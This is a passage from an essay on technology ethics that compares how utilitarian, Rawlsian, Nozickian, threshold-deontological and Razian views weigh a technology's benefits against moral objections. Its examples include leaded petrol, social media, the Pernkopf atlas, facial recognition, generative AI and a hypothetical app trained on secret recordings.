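4. It grows stronger, because whatever makes the technology useful also does the harm.

| | Benefit outweighs it | Only serious need overcomes it | It stays as it was | It grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Lead poisoning | – | A union's opposition to any progress that seriously injures people | – |
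| TikTok and Instagram | Wasted time, lower spirits | – | – | Isolation of people who stay away |
| Dachau data and Pernkopf atlas | Distress of victims' relatives | Benefiting from the bodies of the dead | Nobody asked the victims | Encouragement of new crimes |
| Modified food | Risks to health | – | Unnaturalness | Dependence on a company that owns the seed |
| Amish telephone | Party-line gossip | – | A member's promise to obey the church | Lost visits |
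| Facial recognition | Mistaken stops | Live scanning, under European law | – | Loss of anonymity in public |
| Generative AI | Energy use, poor output | Rewarding unlicensed training, by the Catholic rules | Unlicensed training, for those who want a veto; treatment of data workers | Lost jobs, concentrated power, convincing fakes |
| Vaccines grown in fetal cells | – | Remote cooperation in abortion, for the Vatican | The same cooperation, for the bishops who disagreed | – |

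People object to most of these technologies for several kinds of reasons, so answering one objection often leaves the others unanswered. For example, making facial recognition more accurate addresses only the complaint about mistaken stops.

The vaccines appear in two columns because the Vatican and the bishops judged the same facts differently. Whether a benefit can overcome an objection depends on a person's moral theory. Whether an objection grows is mostly a matter of cause and effect, and a growing harm may still be worth accepting if the benefit grows faster. (Leaded petrol did more harm as sales rose, but its benefit rose too, and each gallon was as bad as the last.)

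Instagram can become more useful to someone either because the app improves or because being without an account gets worse. In the invented example, the student's utility was −20 as a user and −70 as the only person she knew without an account, so the app's usefulness to her was 50. If the company improves the app until her utility as a user is +10, its usefulness to her rises to 80 and she is no longer in a trap. If the company instead hides more posts from people without accounts, so that quitting would leave her at −100, the app's usefulness also rises to 80, but she is still at −20. An economist who offered her money to quit would find that she required the same amount in both cases.

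### Counting every benefit

Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure consequences by how well off people are. They count every benefit, so a technology's usefulness always matters to them, but they also count its effects on people other than its users. Leaded petrol had a benefit worth pennies a gallon, but the damage it did to children was far larger.

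Substitutes matter to a consequentialist too, because they shrink the benefit. If a modern atlas shows the nerve as clearly as Pernkopf's does, using Pernkopf's adds almost no benefit to weigh against the relatives' distress. But a consequentialist can't accept a rule that convenience never counts, because if enough people each gained a little from the atlas, their gains would eventually outweigh the distress.

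### The slaveholder's gains

In 1958 the American philosopher John Rawls argued that some gains shouldn't go into the total at all. His example was slavery. A utilitarian can condemn it by saying that the slaveholder gains less than the slave and the rest of society lose. Rawls agreed that slavery was unjust but rejected this way of showing it, because it treats the slaveholder's profit as a point in slavery's favour that merely happens to lose. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

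1. A practice is just if it fits principles that everyone involved could accept when committing themselves in advance, without knowing what position they would end up in.
2. A slaveholder wouldn't accept a principle that allowed slavery if he might turn out to be a slave.
3. So he has no moral claim to what he gains as a slaveholder.
4. A gain to which he has no moral claim is no reason to keep the practice. Nobody has to show that something else outweighs it, because it has "no weight at all".

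Rawls allowed that a society might be excused for tolerating slavery for a while, for instance if it could only end the practice piece by piece, but he held that the slaveholder's profit could never be part of the excuse.

He also set out the utilitarian's reply, which is that utilitarians will condemn slavery in practice because it is nearly always less efficient than free labour and an extra pound does less for a rich man than for a poor one. They can add that believing slavery is wrong regardless of total utility is useful because it protects a very good rule, even though the belief is strictly an error. The economist John Harsanyi made a different objection to the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, he argued that people choosing principles in advance would choose utilitarianism. Someone who is equally likely to end up in any position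 has reason to want the average position to be as good as possible.

Rawls still seems right about slavery, since it is hard to believe that anyone needs to know the price of cotton before condemning it. But his argument helps less with disputes about technology. It excludes only the gains that people make by holding an unjust position over someone else. The woman whose surgeon used the Pernkopf atlas held no such position, so her relief from pain still counts. The argument also works only once we know that a practice is unjust, which is what novelists and AI companies disagree about. Neither side can settle that disagreement by declaring that the other's gains don't count.

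### Means that no gain justifies

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick started from a similar complaint about utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person can sensibly put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse month later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, accepting a loss to some people for a greater gain to others. Nozick objected that society is made up of separate people, with no single being who suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain. Sacrificing one person for the rest simply "uses him and benefits the others".

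Nozick concluded that rights work as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. They even rule out violating a right to prevent more violations of the same right. If the only way to stop a murderer from killing three people is to kill an innocent fourth, Nozick says nobody may do it. Unlike Rawls, he can accept that saving the three would be a real benefit and still hold that killing the fourth person is not a permissible way to get it.

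The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* finds gaps in this argument. A utilitarian needn't believe in any social being, since he can hold that it makes sense to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. And even if nobody has to sacrifice herself for others, it takes a further argument to show that others may never impose a sacrifice on her. Richard Arneson objects in *Side Constraints, Lockean Individual Rights, and the Moral Basis of Libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". This seems fair, because the separateness of people matters but hardly shows that a man may not break a stranger's umbrella to save a child.

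Nozick softened his view in two places. In a footnote he left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". For a time he also argued that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if they fully compensate her, although elsewhere in the book he treats a property right as the right to decide. These last two positions match the two demands that writers make of AI companies. A levy on the companies would satisfy the writers' rights if compensation is enough, but writers are entitled to a veto if their right is a right to decide.

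Side constraints can make a theory more permissive. Posting party photographs violates nobody's rights, so Nozick would have to let adults use Instagram even if it did more harm than good overall, and he would object to a government that stopped them.

#### Constraints and risk

Technologies mostly create a risk of wronging people, and absolute constraints handle risk badly. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to jail an innocent person. If any chance of doing so is enough to forbid an act, the police can't arrest anyone, with or without cameras. If only certainty is enough, the rule will almost never apply. Forbidding acts whose risk exceeds some level, say 1 per cent, raises two problems. Somebody has to explain why the level should be 1 per cent and not 2, and a police force could make a thousand arrests that each fall below it while being almost sure to jail at least one innocent person.

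### Constraints that give way

Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints think these constraints give way when enough is at stake, a view called threshold or moderate deontology. On this view, a person may not kill one innocent person to save two or three others, but may do so to save some larger number. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty as an example. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, repeats the legal philosopher Michael Moore's comparison with a dam, behind which water can rise for a long time before it spills over into the valley.

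The legal scholar Larry Alexander attacked the view in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). He thinks any threshold is arbitrary. If torturing an innocent person is permissible to save 1,000 lives, why not to save 900? A threshold can also wrongly make endangering people look like a solution. Suppose 999 people are in danger, one too few to justify killing an innocent person to save them. If someone drags one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible and saves all 1,000.

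The easiest reply, that thresholds are vague like the point at which a man becomes bald, is inadequate. Vagueness can explain why nobody knows exactly where the line is, but not why one more life should make a forbidden killing permissible. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) rejects the same reply in a parallel debate about which beings count morally.

Cook proposes setting thresholds by people's common moral intuitions, and notes that most people would set a lower one for lying than for murder. Psychologists who varied the numbers of lives saved and lost in moral dilemmas have found signs that many people think in terms of thresholds. But intuitions depend heavily on the question asked. Taken literally, the survey answers about fishing methods that kill dolphins would mean there is no threshold at all.

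Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, has a better answer. He argues that the more stringent obligation takes priority both below and above the threshold. The duty not to kill is much more stringent than the duty to save one person, so it takes priority when few lives are at stake. When enough lives are at stake, the duty to save everyone in danger becomes more stringent still and takes priority instead. On this account, the threshold is just the point where that change happens, and nobody chooses where it falls. Dragging someone into danger is also wrong, which ought to count against the killing that follows.

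This reply makes the theory start to look like weighing benefits against harms, with extra weight on one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontology notes that some versions may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what a person does herself. That may trouble philosophers, but it matters less to the people on whom a company tests a technology. They are much safer if the benefit has to be fifty times as large as the harm than if it only has to be slightly larger. Someone who prefers absolute constraints because thresholds are arbitrary will still have to choose an equally arbitrary level of risk.

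### Benefits that should not guide a decision

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way to set benefits aside, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains it with a parent who promises to choose a school by considering only the child's interests. The best school is expensive and far away. The promise does not reduce the burden of the fees and the journey, but it rules them out as reasons for choosing a worse school.

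*Requiem for a Concept* (Moore 2023) distinguishes three things that setting benefits aside can mean. The excluded benefits might lose their power to make an act right, which is close to what Rawls said of the slaveholder's profit. People might have to avoid thinking about the benefits, or they might be free to think about them as long as they don't act on them. Raz meant only the last. On his view, a surgeon who has promised not to use the Pernkopf atlas for convenience may admit that it would save her ten minutes.

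Heuer finds a gap in Raz's account. A doctor who forgets an important test has failed in her duty, but she hasn't acted for an excluded reason, because forgetting isn't acting for a reason at all. Heuer therefore adds that a person should do what the non-excluded reasons favour.

The idea fits the Amish well. A farmer who promised to obey his church knows that a telephone in the kitchen would save him a walk, but he may not break his promise for that reason. The promise need not exclude every reason. The telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes suggest that the churches took medical emergencies more seriously than convenience. Institutions do something similar. The High Court, for example, set aside evidence on how well London's cameras worked without denying that they worked.

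Exclusion also helps to explain why only serious need can overcome some objections. In its reasoning about vaccines, the Vatican in effect disregards convenience, however great, and asks whether there is a grave danger that nothing else can meet. But Moore points out that Raz himself scarcely applied exclusion to ordinary moral rules such as the ban on killing. The idea describes how a rule can keep a benefit from counting, but someone still has to show that such a rule exists and which benefits it excludes.

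### An app trained on secret recordings

Suppose a company invents an app that takes dictation and can also detect an oncoming stroke from a person's voice. To keep the app accurate, the company secretly records 1,000 tenants a year in flats it owns. Some recordings leak, and marriages and jobs end as a result.

One point in the table below is worth a month of healthy life. In the original version, the app prevents 80 strokes a year at 50 points each, and gives each of a million dictation users 0.01 points of convenience. Each tenant loses 5 points on average. The other versions have either ten times as many dictation users or ten times as many prevented strokes.

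| | Original app | More dictation | More strokes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Convenience | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Company's profit | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm to tenants | −5,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| **Total** | **+10,000** | **+109,000** | **+46,000** |
| Consequentialist | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Rawls | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
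| Nozick | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Threshold of five times the harm | Forbid | Allow | Allow |
| Raz, with convenience and profit excluded | Forbid | Forbid | Allow |

The consequentialist considers only whether the total is positive. Rawls would ask whether the landlord could accept the practice if he might turn out to be a tenant, and presumably he couldn't. Nozick objects because the tenants didn't consent. The threshold is lower than Nagel's fifty because secretly recording people is less serious than killing them, but it still requires benefits of 25,000 points, and the original app provides only 15,000.

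The threshold view and the Razian view differ over the version with more dictation. Its gain is nearly all convenience, and amounts to only about seven hours' worth a year for each user. If a threshold view adds up every benefit, enough dictation will justify the recordings. Many people will find that hard to accept, and a threshold theorist could avoid it by counting only averted disasters. She would then agree with the Razian about all three versions, but not about an app that prevented twice as many strokes as the original. That app's 8,000 points would outweigh the harm to the tenants, which is enough for the Razian, but would fall far short of the threshold.

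Rawls and Nozick agree about all three versions, but they would disagree if the company chose whom to record at random from all million users, including its own directors. Each user would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5 points, an expected loss of 0.005, against an expected gain of 0.014 from dictation and stroke warnings. People who didn't know whether they would be recorded might well accept that, although Rawls could answer that privacy is a liberty they wouldn't trade. Nozick would want each user's actual consent. If he accepted compensation instead, the company would owe the tenants 5,000 points, five times its profit. It could still pay by charging its users more, since they gain 10,000 points from dictation alone.

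Suppose volunteers agree, for a fee, to let the company record them on days they don't know in advance. The data are just as good, and paying the volunteers lowers the total for the original app by 500 points, from 15,000 to 14,500. That is still more than the 10,000 from secret recording, so even the consequentialist now forbids secret recording, and the other theories all permit using the volunteers. The theories conflict only until someone finds such a substitute, so it makes sense to look for one before arguing about thresholds.

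### Whether a moral objection is evidence about usefulness

A moral objection to a technology doesn't by itself show that the technology is of little use, though critics who raise one often draw that conclusion. Heuer mentions the objection that an obligation can't stop something valuable from being valuable. The parent's promise doesn't lower the school fees, and Pernkopf's plates show the nerves just as clearly despite the murder of prisoners in Vienna.

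Some ethical objections do bear on usefulness, because harm to a technology's users makes it less useful to them. Drivers and their children breathed the lead in their own cars' exhaust. People who scroll for longer than they mean to lose time they wanted for something else. A student who wants to learn to program gets less from an assistant that does the work for her. In each case, the moral objection and the doubt about usefulness rest on the same fact. Hidden harms matter most, because users who don't know about them will overrate the product, and their enthusiasm will mislead everyone else.

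Harm to other people is different because it does not make a technology less useful to its user. Lead in a pedestrian's blood did not affect how well the driver's engine ran. Likewise, a novelist's lost income or the fear that keeps a protester at home does not make the technology that caused it work less well.

Some objections grow stronger as the technology improves, and critics who raise them can undermine their own case by denying that it works. If facial recognition couldn't pick a face out of a crowd, nobody would need to avoid a protest because of it, except for fear of being misidentified. A critic who says that AI will put translators out of work and also that it can't translate is in an awkward position too. Both claims can be true, since an employer might replace good translators with a bad program to save money. McCormick did something like that when he installed worse moulding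 machines to get rid of a union. But a critic who makes both claims should say that she expects employers to accept worse translations.

Wrongdoing can also make the evidence for a product less trustworthy, as it did with Rascher's figures. If a company hides a product's dangers, its claims about the benefits deserve less trust too. This weakens the case that the product works without showing that it fails. Wrongdoing sometimes even suggests that a thing is useful, because people seldom take serious legal risks for something worthless. A company that keeps millions of pirated books, for example, presumably expects them to improve its model.

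A user's own moral aims complicate this a little. Most people want to do their work without wronging anybody, and a tool that involves them in a wrong serves that aim badly. A surgeon who wants to heal her patients without benefiting from the Vienna executions will find the Pernkopf atlas less useful than a colleague who cares only about finding the nerve. But the atlas is less useful to her because she holds the objection, whether or not the objection is sound. The miner who believed that a hand scanner was connected with the Mark of the Beast had just as good a reason to find it useless for his purposes, although it worked well for recording everyone else's attendance.
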